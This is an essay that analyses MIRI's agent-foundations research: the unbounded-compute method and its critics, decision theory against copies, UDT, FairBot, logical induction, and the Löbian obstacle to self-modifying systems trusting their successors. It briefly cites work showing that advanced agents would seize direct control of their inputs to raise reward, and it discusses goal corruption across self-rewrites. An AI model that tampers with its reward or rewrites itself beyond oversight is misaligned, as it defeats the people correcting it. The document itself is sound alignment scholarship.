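In the edition MIRI released on 23 December 2014, Soares and Fallenstein gave delegation its own subsection and put the other three criteria together in the next one. *MIRI's Approach* has no separate criterion of focus. It counts a problem as uncrowded if ordinary research on AI capabilities is unlikely to address it.

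Soares thought people usually accepted these filters, but it isn't clear that MIRI's own problems pass them all. In June 2015 a questioner worried that MIRI might publish ideas that helped others build dangerous AI. Soares admitted that a good theory of logical uncertainty would quite likely bring advanced AI sooner. He would still rather have ten years, ending with practical systems built on a decade of sound theory, than twenty years of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". He said the possible boost to capabilities had to be accepted to keep open a path to aligned AI.

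This may be a sensible trade-off, but it means that logical uncertainty is not a focused problem in the agenda's sense. Another of Soares's examples raises the same difficulty. He wrote that the founders of the AI company DeepMind counted Legg's thesis, which described how to solve reinforcement learning in principle, as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI. Soares offered this as evidence that theory is useful, but it is also evidence that a theory can encourage people to build powerful systems before anyone knows how to align them.

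### Does unlimited computing power simplify the problem?

Several readers objected to the method itself. In the comments on MIRI's post, Jacob Cannell suggested that more computing power might make the problem harder. In Cannell's view, a planner with enormous resources models the far future, where possibilities multiply exponentially, and defining a reasonable goal over all of them is almost impossible. Cannell would have started with a small model and let it grow together with the values, as happens in children. Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power can leave some of it unused.

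Kaj Sotala thought this missed the danger that the assumption could lead researchers to look for solutions in the wrong places, even if it made the problem no harder. AIXI has enough computing power to replace all its rough models with a single true one, and the question of where the carbon atoms have gone arises only once it does. A real machine would keep several models and use the most detailed one only when the extra precision justified the extra computation. Its designers would still have to ensure that the right arrangements of subatomic particles counted as carbon. But Sotala thought they would need to solve this to build any general AI, so he expected ordinary researchers to do it, probably by experiment. Steinhardt agreed.

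If Sotala was right, ontology identification is a real problem but doesn't meet MIRI's requirement that a problem be uncrowded. MIRI could reply that AIXI, given enough computing power, would do very well at scored tasks without ever identifying atoms in its model of the world. Great capability therefore does not strictly require a solution. Whether this is also true of systems with limited resources is an empirical question, and neither side had much evidence in 2015.

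Cannell also questioned whether intelligence has a neat theory at all. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, where engineers combine many special-purpose approximations and judge them by experiment because they are too complicated to analyse. Soares answered that he wasn't looking for exact solutions and would readily accept a solution that relied heavily on statistics. His example was the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from databases of logical sentences and many improvised rules. Their builders could have said that nothing better was possible. But Judea Pearl and others later developed probabilistic graphical models, which Soares said had replaced a whole class of these improvised methods.

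Cannell disputed the history. He said graphical models had quickly replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. In robotics, vision and speech recognition, he said, the improvised systems dominated for decades, until neural networks began to replace them. He added that the networks' solutions were more complex than the rules they replaced, although the code people had to write was much simpler.

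In his comment about expert systems, Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm, and asked whether Cannell instead expected to hear that it was just a big neural network trained for a long time. The second answer is much closer to the truth for today's large language models, so Soares seems to have been wrong about how people would build capable systems. He could still be right about the claim that began his post, that it is dangerous to build them without knowing how they work.

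Another critic on LessWrong complained that AIXI had been no use in developing practical AI and that the best existing systems were not cut-down versions of it. The critic wrote that it would be embarrassing if developers came to MIRI for safety features and learned that it had nothing that would work on a finite machine. The reply was that people who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with less.

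That reply is logically sound, because a program that works on a small computer also works on a large one. Anybody who finds a practical solution has therefore found a solution in principle too, so the idealised problem is no harder than the real one. But this doesn't show that solving the idealised problem first is the quickest way to solve the real one.

AIXI did have some use in safety research, because its definition is exact enough for people to prove things about agents of its type. In 2011, for example, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of advanced agent would take direct control of their own inputs to get more reward.

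Soares also answered the commenter who thought that safety and capability had to develop together. He agreed that a prototype of a general AI would be immensely valuable, but nobody had one, and he thought it imprudent to neglect safety until somebody did. In the meantime, people could look for an idealised solution. Another commenter preferred the example of bridges and aircraft, whose designers knew the basic physics but still needed experiments because materials and air flow behaved in complicated ways. Soares agreed that experiments are necessary both before and after the theory, but he didn't think anyone should try to build a 747 without knowing the physics.

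He even accepted that people might produce general intelligence by accumulating heuristics, much as evolution did, though he doubted that this was the safest route. He chose not to work on the AI programs of 2014 mainly because they seemed too unlike a general AI for the lessons to carry over. That reason becomes weaker as practical systems become more general, but the argument about missing concepts does not.

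### How MIRI judged the method in 2016

In another question-and-answer session that October, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor described the method more broadly (MIRI, 2016). She said MIRI asked how people could achieve some outcome if they had a certain capability, such as unlimited computing power or access to extremely powerful machine-learning systems.

The problems that remain depend on which capability is assumed. Assuming unlimited computing power leaves ontology identification and naturalized induction. In a footnote to *MIRI's Approach*, Soares mentioned that other people started from the ability to predict human behaviour reliably and asked whether they could reduce alignment to that. That starting point would leave a different list of problems, so MIRI had to justify its choice of simplification as well as the method.

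Soares said in the same session that the method had produced results. In 2015 he had named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Scott Garrabrant then developed logical induction, a way for a reasoner with limited computing power to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Soares counted this as serious progress on two, and perhaps three, of the five problems. He said he would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach if five years had passed without a result of this quality.

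This was a fair test of whether MIRI could turn vague questions into mathematics, but not of whether the mathematics would make AI safer. Soares said logical induction was not a tool for aligning actual systems. According to MIRI, the research advisers of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, did not think that logical uncertainty, decision theory or Vingean reflection was likely to matter for safety. Soares said that he and one of the advisers, Paul Christiano, disagreed about how hard it would be to align an AI system without a correct, principled theory of how it reasons abstractly.

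## Why decision theory and logical uncertainty were chosen

The Open Philanthropy advisers' doubts were understandable. Philosophers have studied decision theory since Pascal, and logicians have assigned probabilities to mathematical statements since at least 1955, but neither group was thinking about the dangers of AI.

Soares and Fallenstein gave much the same reason for studying both topics. They thought people might be able to build a smarter-than-human system with existing, flawed methods, but it would work for reasons nobody quite understood and might do things nobody wanted. They thought the standard way of weighing alternatives was probably good enough to support such a system, but that a system using it "could systematically act in undesirable ways" even if it was otherwise aligned.

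This is a claim about alignment rather than capability. Soares and Fallenstein thought AI researchers could build powerful AI without first repairing decision theory, and this worried them. If they had thought the repair was necessary, MIRI would have had less reason to work on it, because anyone who wanted powerful AI would have had to solve the problem anyway.

When MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda in *New paper* in July 2016, it added a rule for choosing where to start. It said that its older agenda began with the long-term problems that people understood least. MIRI thought these would probably take the most work and were the most likely to change everyone's view of the other problems.

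### What a deterministic agent could have done

MIRI wanted decision theory to provide a procedure for finding the best available action, given an environment, an agent inside it and some preferences. The obvious procedure is to list the actions, work out what would happen if the agent took each one, and pick the action with the best expected result.

It is hard to define what "would happen" if a computer program took an action that it does not take. A deterministic program's code and inputs fix its output, so in a deterministic world it will take exactly one action. If that action is to turn left, the program never turns right, and the claim that its code outputs "right" on the same input is false in the same way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false.

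A chess program avoids this difficulty because its model of the game doesn't include the program itself, so it can consider any move without contradicting the rest of the model. When an agent is part of the world it models, the model includes the agent's own code. If that code makes the agent turn left, supposing that it does anything else contradicts the model.

Ordinary logic does not help, because it treats an "if" statement with a false premise as true whatever its conclusion. If the program in fact turns left, then "if it turns right, it will win a million dollars" and "if it turns right, it will explode" are both true. An agent that chose by searching for proofs of such statements could choose very badly. It might first find a proof that turning right leads to disaster, and turn left for that reason. Turning left makes the premise false and the statement true, so the proof contains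 no mistake. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, implies that an agent can find proofs like this.

Probabilities can mislead an agent in a similar way. For example, a robot might need to turn right to reach a grocery store but be almost certain that its program will output "left". It considers what would probably be true if it found itself turning right, and the most likely explanation is a hardware fault. A robot with faulty hardware may crash, so it turns left, away from the store. This can happen whenever the robot is more certain of what its program will output than of its hardware working correctly.

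The standard fix is Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning. To evaluate an action, the agent cuts the links in its model between the action and its causes, sets the action directly, and works out the effects. A robot that reasons this way doesn't conclude from its action that its hardware has failed, because it has cut the link between the two. MIRI had a different objection to causal reasoning, involving an agent that has a copy of itself.

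### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent gets:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, with the same code and inputs. An agent that reasons causally treats the copy's move as fixed, because nothing the agent does can physically affect the copy. If *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates, the agent expects 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1, whatever *p* is. So the agent defects, the copy does too, and each gets 1.

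But the players run the same code on the same inputs, so they make the same move, and two of the four cells cannot occur. The agent will get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so an agent that takes this into account cooperates.

Many philosophers would still defect, including David Lewis, who discussed the dilemma between two similar players in 1979. On this view, the agent can't affect the other player's move, and each player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does. Defenders of this view hold that agents that cooperate with their copies end up richer only because their opponents are more generous.

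In MIRI's October 2016 question session, Soares said that philosophers usually ask which decision sounds reasonable in the first person, whereas MIRI often asked how somebody could program a deterministic robot to solve decision problems reliably. A programmer who is about to install the same code in two robots should clearly install code that cooperates. Lewis could still be right about what a player should do once the code is installed, and the two sides have partly been answering different questions.

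This may be one reason why the work found so few supporters in philosophy. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, acknowledged in the same session that no leading decision theorist had given it a significant public endorsement. An academic decision theorist refereed a later paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on functional decision theory, which develops the same ideas. Unusually, the referee published the report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, to explain why the theory seemed wrong and, separately, why it had won little support among academics.

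Exact copies are a special case, though not an unusual one for software. Soares and Fallenstein also considered an opponent that makes the same move as the agent only 98% of the time. If the moves match with probability *m* whichever move the agent makes, cooperating is worth 2*m* and defecting is worth *m* + 3(1 − *m*), or 3 − 2*m*. Cooperating is better if *m* is above 75%. At 98%, cooperating is worth 1.96 and defecting is worth 1.04.

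This calculation is too simple, because a 98% match can arise in different ways. The opponent might be the same algorithm written in another programming language and running on slightly unreliable hardware. Or it might be an unrelated program that happened to agree with the agent in 98 of the last 100 games, in which case it is far from clear that the opponent would have moved differently if the agent had. Evidential decision theory, the main rival to causal decision theory, has the agent treat its move only as evidence about the opponent's. MIRI wanted a theory that could distinguish these cases by the reason for the match.

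### Supposing that a program does what it doesn't

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give. Some are easy to judge, such as "If this code cooperated, its exact copy would cooperate too." It is much harder to say what else would be different. Suppose a program multiplies two large numbers correctly. If it had printed a different answer, would a program that uses another method have printed that answer too? Would arithmetic itself be different?

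Pearl's method needs a diagram of which facts depend on which. For physical causes, people can often draw one by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. But nobody can change the output of a fixed algorithm on a fixed input to see what happens to the rest of mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein therefore listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem.

Among the promising leads, they named *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed on LessWrong in 2009. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of an algorithm, wherever in the world that algorithm is running, so it takes its copies into account automatically. It also chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a rule that gives an action for every observation it might make. It picks the policy π with the highest value of

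Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, π)

The sum is over all possible worlds *w*. *P*(*w*) is the probability the agent assigned to *w* before it observed anything, and *U*(*w*, π) is how good the outcome in *w* would be if the agent's algorithm followed π. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent never revises *P* after observing anything.

In a standard example, someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks for his $100. An agent that has updated on this result refuses, because by now paying can only lose it money. The updateless agent pays, because by the original probabilities a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

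Many people find this absurd. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes it more gently, as the agent cooperating with its past self, without changing the recommendations. Before the toss, almost anybody would sign a contract to pay on heads, and the updateless agent acts as though it had signed.

Soares and Fallenstein cited Daniel Hintze's 2014 work for the claim that UDT systematically outperforms causal decision theory. This is plausible for problems in which other agents copy or predict the agent. But it is easy to invent a predictor that fines anybody who follows UDT, so the comparison depends on which problems one counts as fair. The hardest part of the formula is calculating *U*(*w*, π), because the agent has to know what would happen if its algorithm followed a policy that it does not follow. This again requires a theory of logical counterfactuals.

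### Programs that read each other's code

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues solved a special case in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they move.

Game theorists already knew that such programs could cooperate. A program can compare its opponent's code with its own, cooperate if the two are identical, and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither can do better by submitting a different one, so the pair is called a *program equilibrium*. But the arrangement is fragile, because a single extra space in one program makes both players defect.

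Bárász and colleagues based the decision on proofs instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. If its logic proves only true things, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their code differs. Each one's cooperation depends on proving that the other will cooperate, and Löb's theorem implies that both find the proof.

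FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when it could have had 3. Their PrudentBot has an extra condition. It cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger logic, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. With the payoffs above, the two programs earn:

| | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
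| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

This partly answers the question of what counts as a copy. The players can have different code, and one can even be more ruthless than the other, as long as each can prove the right things about the other. Soares and Fallenstein were encouraged by the result and noted that it came with a working implementation in the programming language Haskell.

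The programs are very simple, though, and the basic model sets no limit on how long they can search for a proof. An agent facing a large, complicated opponent could rarely prove what the opponent would do. It would have to guess, even if it had the opponent's complete source code. Standard probability theory does not explain how to make such guesses.

### Knowing the machine but not the outcome

The agenda explains this with a box that has one chute going in and two coming out. The box contains a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated contraption that drops a ball into one of the two exits. Suppose a reasoner has narrowed the contents down to two equally likely machines, one that sends the ball to the top exit and one that sends it to the bottom. The reasoner gives each exit a probability of 50%.

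Somebody then opens the box and gives the reasoner the machine's complete blueprint. In standard probability theory, the reasoner's probability for the top exit must immediately become 0 or 100%, because the blueprint determines the answer and the theory assigns full probability to everything that follows from what one knows. A person, though, might study the blueprint for an hour and still say 60%.

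This assumption, which logicians call *logical omniscience*, also underlies game theory and Bayesian networks. It does little harm when the consequences are easy to work out, but a system that has to predict the effects of a plan, or of running a piece of software, mostly can't work them out. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that almost all of a smarter-than-human system's reasoning would involve logical uncertainty, and that it was "vitally important" for this reasoning to be trustworthy.

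One natural remedy is to let the reasoner consider logically impossible worlds, such as one in which this machine sends the ball the wrong way. The reasoner treats any assignment of "true" and "false" to mathematical sentences as possible until it finds a contradiction. For example, it can consider a world in which 1,147 is prime until it multiplies 31 by 37.

It also needs some initial probabilities for these worlds, and researchers repeatedly had trouble choosing them. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues described a set of probabilities with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no program could even approximate it. Demski and Christiano had each proposed alternatives. Soares and Fallenstein were not fully satisfied with either, and said it was not yet clear which properties one should want or which were possible.

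### A market in mathematical claims

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI found a much better answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). They began with a condition that any good reasoner's probabilities should meet, and derived the other properties from it.

"Logical Induction" models the reasoner as a stock market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. A separate program outputs more proven theorems each day. The traders are also programs. On day *n*, a trader specifies what it would buy and sell at each possible set of prices, and its computing time may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

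The condition is that no such trader can make unlimited profits while its losses stay limited. Each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the announced theorems don't yet rule out. The trader beats the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues' "Logical Induction" adapts an old argument for the ordinary laws of probability, which is that anyone whose probabilities break those laws will accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose money. A reasoner with limited time can't avoid every such combination, since finding them all would require logical omniscience. The paper therefore requires only that the reasoner can't be exploited by opponents whose betting strategies can be computed fairly quickly.

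Suppose that each day the market opens trading in a new share, and that the share for day *n* pays $1 if the 10ⁿ-th decimal digit of pi is a 7. Every known way of computing that digit takes far too long for the traders to use. If the market keeps pricing new shares at 30 cents, a trader can sell them. If the digits behave as though they were random, the trader has to pay out on about one share in ten, so it earns an average of about 20 cents a share, or $200 on a thousand shares.

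Until somebody computes a digit, the trader might still lose 70 cents on that share, and the rules count this possible loss against it. So it waits for old shares to pay out before it sells many more. But the market runs for ever, so if the price stayed that high, the trader's profits would grow without limit and the market would fail the condition. It would also fail if the price stayed at 2 cents, because another trader would then profit by buying. The opening price of new shares therefore has to approach 10 cents.

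When the theorem-proving program reaches a particular digit, the price of that share moves to $0 or $1. Until then, the reasoner assigns a sensible probability, 10%, to a claim whose truth or falsity is already determined.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a program can produce prices that meet the condition. Each day, the program considers one more trader and finds prices at which all the traders so far, with their losses capped, together make almost no profit. The researchers showed that the price of every sentence approaches a fixed value over time, and that these final values obey the ordinary laws of probability.

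### What logical induction left undone

The method is far too slow for practical use. Most of its guarantees also concern the long run, and they set no useful limit on how long the reasoner may hold an unreasonable belief about a particular question. The digits of pi are a favourable case because they provide endless similar questions to learn from, whereas someone about to switch on a powerful system wants a good answer to a single question at that time.

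In MIRI's 2016 session, Soares, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, called the result mathematically exciting but not that big. Bensinger reported that Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist, found it important and theoretically interesting. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by some of the results that led up to it.

Logical induction did give MIRI an approach to try in decision theory. According to the same session, researchers could now write down models of agents that used it to reason about the world, and in some cases these agents learned sensible beliefs about their own and other agents' actions. An agent that is unsure of its own output can at least consider the alternatives without contradicting itself.

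But logical induction does not combine well with UDT. An updateless agent needs to start with a full list of possible worlds, so that learning only rules some of them out. A logical inductor starts out knowing very little, and learning changes the structure of its beliefs as well as their content. It must either commit to a policy at the start, using the worst beliefs it will ever have, or wait until it knows more and no longer be updateless. So MIRI's best result on logical uncertainty did not complete its preferred approach to decision theory.

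### The objection that this is ordinary AI theory

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein raised a further objection to their own agenda, one that would apply even to a complete theory of both subjects. Some people thought the agenda sounded like generic theoretical AI research and wondered why it didn't concentrate on constraining AI systems or teaching them human values.

MIRI agreed that progress in these areas might make intelligent systems of every kind easier to design, but argued that it would make aligned systems "drastically" easier to design. The later edition softened "drastically" to "markedly". MIRI supported this claim by returning to its chess analogy, arguing that a shortcut is easier to trust once people know what it is meant to approximate.

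The reply depends on theory helping alignment more than capability, and the best reason to expect this follows from MIRI's argument about testing. Trial and error can make a system more capable because poor performance shows up in tests, as when a weak chess program loses games. But it won't reveal a flaw that matters only outside the tests. Theory may therefore be indispensable for building a safe system, even if people can build a capable one without it.

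This is a good argument, but it applies equally to any gap in people's understanding of AI. To justify work on counterfactuals in particular, MIRI also had to show that mistakes about them could do serious harm. In the copy dilemma, the agent loses one point. Blackmail is a more worrying example. Once someone has made a credible threat, a causal reasoner pays if the payment is smaller than the threatened damage, and anyone who can predict this has a reason to threaten it. An agent with a policy of refusing would receive fewer threats if others could predict that policy. The agenda gives no such example and mentions only that real agents will have to deal with others who can predict them fairly well.

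MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to cope with it, and because understanding how a system reasons should help people direct that reasoning toward the right goals. Soares said in 2017 that he and his colleagues weren't picturing a concrete failure that was likely to occur if developers didn't understand the subject. This rationale is a weaker claim than the agenda's warning about systems that systematically misbehave, and it is harder to test because it doesn't predict any particular failure.

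In its July 2016 announcement, MIRI compared its two agendas with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research programme for machine learning that Amodei and others had just published. Work on realistic world-models had rough counterparts in both of the other agendas, but decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection had none. MIRI could take this as a sign that these topics were neglected, though a critic could equally say that people trying to make learning systems safe had not found any need for them.

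### Whether a capable system would work it out for itself

Another way to avoid the research is to leave it to AI systems. Soares and Fallenstein considered a fairly careful version of this plan. People would build a system that makes good enough decisions, confine it to areas where they trust those decisions, and let it develop a better decision theory, perhaps by working out how humans would have wanted it to decide.

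They answered that people did not yet know enough even for this indirect approach. To trust the outcome, people would have to understand the obstacles well enough to judge whether the system could overcome them. They would also have to be able to state the task. For example, someone who knows Bayesian probability theory can ask a machine for faster ways to approximate it, but someone who has never heard of the theory can only ask for "good ways to update probabilities" and can't easily tell whether the machine has answered the right question.

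Neither reason requires the system to mislead anyone. Soares and Fallenstein cited incentives to manipulate and deceive when they explained why people couldn't delegate corrigibility research, but for decision theory they cited human ignorance.

MIRI was willing to let AI systems improve their own computer vision, because almost any agent has a reason to see better. An agent may not improve its decision theory in the same way, even though bad decisions also cost it points, and the copy dilemma shows why. A causal reasoner does have a reason to change if it learns on Monday that someone will copy it on Tuesday and that the two will play on Wednesday. If it rewrites itself on Monday to cooperate with its copies, the copy will inherit the change, so by its own causal reasoning it expects to get 2 points instead of 1.

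Now suppose someone copied the agent on Sunday. Rewriting itself on Monday has no physical effect on the copy, so by causal reasoning the change would only lower its own score by a point. The agent leaves its code alone, the copy reasons the same way, and both get 1 point. Becoming cleverer doesn't help, because the agent evaluates each proposed repair with the same reasoning that needs repairing.

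The example is strong evidence that more capable systems don't automatically have a better decision theory. It doesn't show that people must have the theory before they build anything powerful. The first powerful systems might be only somewhat more capable than people, and more ordinary methods might be enough to keep them safe. People could then use those systems to help with the theory before building anything much stronger. They'd still have to check the work, and Soares and Fallenstein doubted that people could do this without understanding the subject better. But people can often check an idea they would not have found themselves, and they could start with what MIRI and others had already learned.

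### What MIRI said it was not trying to do

In *Comment on decision theory* (2018), Bensinger said that MIRI worked on counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination because these confusing problems exposed gaps in people's best understanding of what good reasoning is and how it works. He denied that MIRI hoped to find the correct decision theory and install it in an AI, or that it was trying to make sure advanced AI systems were "decision-theoretic", whatever that would involve.

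Bensinger used probability theory as his example, as MIRI had in 2015. He argued that people might build a machine that reasons about probabilities without knowing the theory, but they would be "flying blind". They could not tell in advance which kinds of design were promising, predict how safe or capable a proposed system would be, or find the root cause of a problem. He thought the same was true of counterfactual reasoning, which he considered central to what people mean by general intelligence.

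On this account, designers who understand reasoning in general are better able to foresee what their system will do. This understanding is useful for safety even though the research is generic and may be useful for other things too. The theory is meant to help the designers, even if a capable system could work without it.

The agenda already contained a similar argument about the conceptual tools that designers need, but Bensinger relied on it more heavily in 2018. Its premises differ from those of the warning that a causal reasoner would misbehave. That warning applies only to systems that evaluate their actions by causal reasoning, while Bensinger's argument applies even to systems with no recognisable decision procedure, provided that people can learn something useful about them from a theory of ideal reasoning.

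That last condition is doubtful for systems built by machine learning. UDT and logical induction contribute almost nothing to understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, and ordinary machine-learning theory is much more informative. A defender of MIRI can reply that probability theory, game theory and even causal decision theory helped people design programs like AlphaGo, although the trained networks don't contain any of them in readable form. MIRI hoped for a theory as widely useful as those. By 2018 it had one strong theorem about logical uncertainty and a special case of cooperation between simple programs, but still had no general account of logical counterfactuals.

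## Why self-modifying systems needed a theory of trust in successors

MIRI had a more specific reason for studying Vingean reflection, the last of the four HRAD topics. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably not design a superintelligent system directly, but might instead build a generally intelligent system that then improved itself or built something smarter. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasoned about its successor, because the first system would decide whether to switch the successor on.

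Soares and Fallenstein wrote that existing methods of program verification could ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They considered an artificial general that runs a whole war a different problem, because it can invent strategies nobody expected and has many more chances to affect the future. They conceded in a footnote that a system with perfect reasoning under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors, but they wanted to check its reasoning about successors separately because so much depended on it.

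In MIRI's transcript of the October 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky calls each self-modification "a potentially critical failure" because it changes the AI's code, whereas learning something new leaves the algorithms fixed. A bad rewrite can damage the part of the system that judges later rewrites, leaving nothing in the system to correct the damage. He expected only 10% of the work on Friendly AI to go into the rule from which the AI derives its goals, and the other 90% to go into building the rest of the AI so that this rule kept working throughout self-improvement.

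A property of a design is *reflectively stable* if an agent that could rewrite itself would keep it. Simple goals are usually stable. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to change that goal, because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Causal decision theory is not stable, because a causal reasoner that expects to be copied will rewrite itself beforehand. MIRI wanted to know whether an agent's standard for approving actions could be stable when one of those actions was to build a successor with the same standard.

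### How small risks add up

In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview with Muehlhauser, Fallenstein imagined an AI that rewrites itself billions of times. If each rewrite has an independent chance *p* of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals survive *N* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The acceptable risk per rewrite shrinks quickly:

| Number of rewrites | Chance of survival if each rewrite carries a 1-in-1,000 risk | Risk per rewrite that gives a 99% chance of survival |
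| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | practically none | about 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | practically none | about 1 in 100 billion |

Fallenstein gave 1 in 100 billion as a level of risk that would be low enough. In her view, experiments could never show that the risk was that low, because the AI has to decide early on whether a rewrite will still have good results after it has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, and it can't simulate that without already having the solar system's resources. She argued that the only known way to be so confident about an untested situation is a computer-checked formal proof. A cosmic ray could still hit a transistor, but the AI could prove that a program works on an ideal computer and use error correction to handle faults in the real one.

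Steinhardt doubted that the risks had to accumulate like this. He said he would first try a martingale, a kind of random process that can be used to limit the chance of failure over extremely long periods. Suppose somebody can define a danger score that is never negative and show that no rewrite raises its expected value. If the score starts at 1 and disaster requires it to reach 100, the chance of disaster is at most 1%, however many rewrites there are.

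Fallenstein replied that this allows slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but that most rewrites would still require extreme confidence. This understates the method's benefit, since the bound in the example doesn't get worse with the number of rewrites. But she was right that the main difficulty remains. Somebody has to show that a given rewrite doesn't raise the expected danger, which requires reasoning about how a smarter system will behave.

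Yudkowsky wanted much the same property as Steinhardt. He wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning to rule out a separate chance of error each time the AI rewrote itself. He expected something like theorem-proving to achieve this at the core of the system, with ordinary probabilistic reasoning around it.

### Why the parent can't check every action

Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that a parent system cannot judge a smarter successor by working out what the successor would do in every situation and checking that each action is safe. A parent able to do this would already know all of its successor's actions, so the successor would not be any smarter. They took the name "Vingean principle" for this observation from a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

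Deep Blue's programmers, for example, couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, they would have been able to play as well as it did. But they knew its goal and how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to expect that it would choose moves that led to a win.

A parent AI would have to do something similar. It might reason that its successor acts only on sound arguments and shares its goals, so whatever the successor does will be good by the parent's standards. The Löbian obstacle arises when the parent tries to turn this into a proof.

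### The Löbian obstacle, step by step

In Fallenstein's toy model, an AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. It writes its proofs in a formal theory *T*, a set of axioms and inference rules strong enough for arithmetic. The AI is considering a successor that also uses *T* and has the same standard for acting.

1. The successor will take an action *b* only if *T* proves "*b* is safe". The parent can confirm this by reading the successor's code.
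2. The parent doesn't know which actions the successor will choose. So for every possible action *b*, it has to prove in *T* that if *T* proves "*b* is safe", then *b* is safe.
3. Löb's theorem applies to any statement φ. If *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", then *T* also proves φ.
4. So if the parent completed step 2, *T* would prove that every action is safe, including the release of a deadly virus.
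5. If *T* proves only true things, it does not prove this. The parent therefore can't complete step 2, and it can't approve the successor.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent theory of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", and add "φ is false" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged theory can prove that *T* does not prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "φ is false" to *T* leads to a contradiction only if *T* proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that *T* proves φ.

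The result is strange because the parent may know that the virus is dangerous, and *T* may even prove it. But if *T* were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the virus is safe, and the successor might find that proof. To rule this out, the parent would have to prove in *T* that *T* is consistent.

The parent in this example has trouble approving its successor even though both have the same good goals and neither deceives anyone. The successor doesn't even have to be smarter, since the parent would have the same trouble approving an exact copy of itself.

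The parent AI's builders trust *T*, the theory they gave it, or they would have chosen a different one. Fallenstein asked why the AI shouldn't be able to trust *T* as they do.

Because of this obstacle, an AI that strictly followed the standard would refuse to build a successor, which would be frustrating but harmless. The danger is that developers would then replace the standard with some looser way of approving successors that nobody understood, perhaps because a competitor had already done so. MIRI's argument therefore depends on there being some pressure to keep improving the system.

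### A ladder of weaker theories

The parent can approve a successor that uses weaker mathematics. Call the original theory *T*₀, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true. A parent that reasons in *T*₁ can complete step 2 for a successor that reasons in *T*₀. *T*₂ adds the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on.

An AI that starts with *T*₁₀₀ can build a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can build one that uses *T*₉₈. After a hundred generations the AI uses *T*₀ and can't approve another successor of this kind. Logicians can extend this sequence of theories beyond the finite numbers, but every descent through it still ends after a finite number of steps. A single theory that included the assumption that everything it proves is true would avoid the descent, but by Löb's theorem it would prove everything.

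Designers could start a trillion rungs up, which would be enough for Fallenstein's billions of rewrites. This might work as an engineering fix. But each AI would trust its successor only because the successor's mathematics was weaker than its own, which is an odd reason to trust a system meant to be smarter. The fix also doesn't explain why people find it reasonable to trust a system that reasons as they do.

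### Agents that tile

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve successors very similar to themselves. In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky (2016) compared these agents to repeating tiles on a plane. A draft of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper appeared in June 2013. The announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, described work at two MIRI workshops, the first with Bárász and Christiano.

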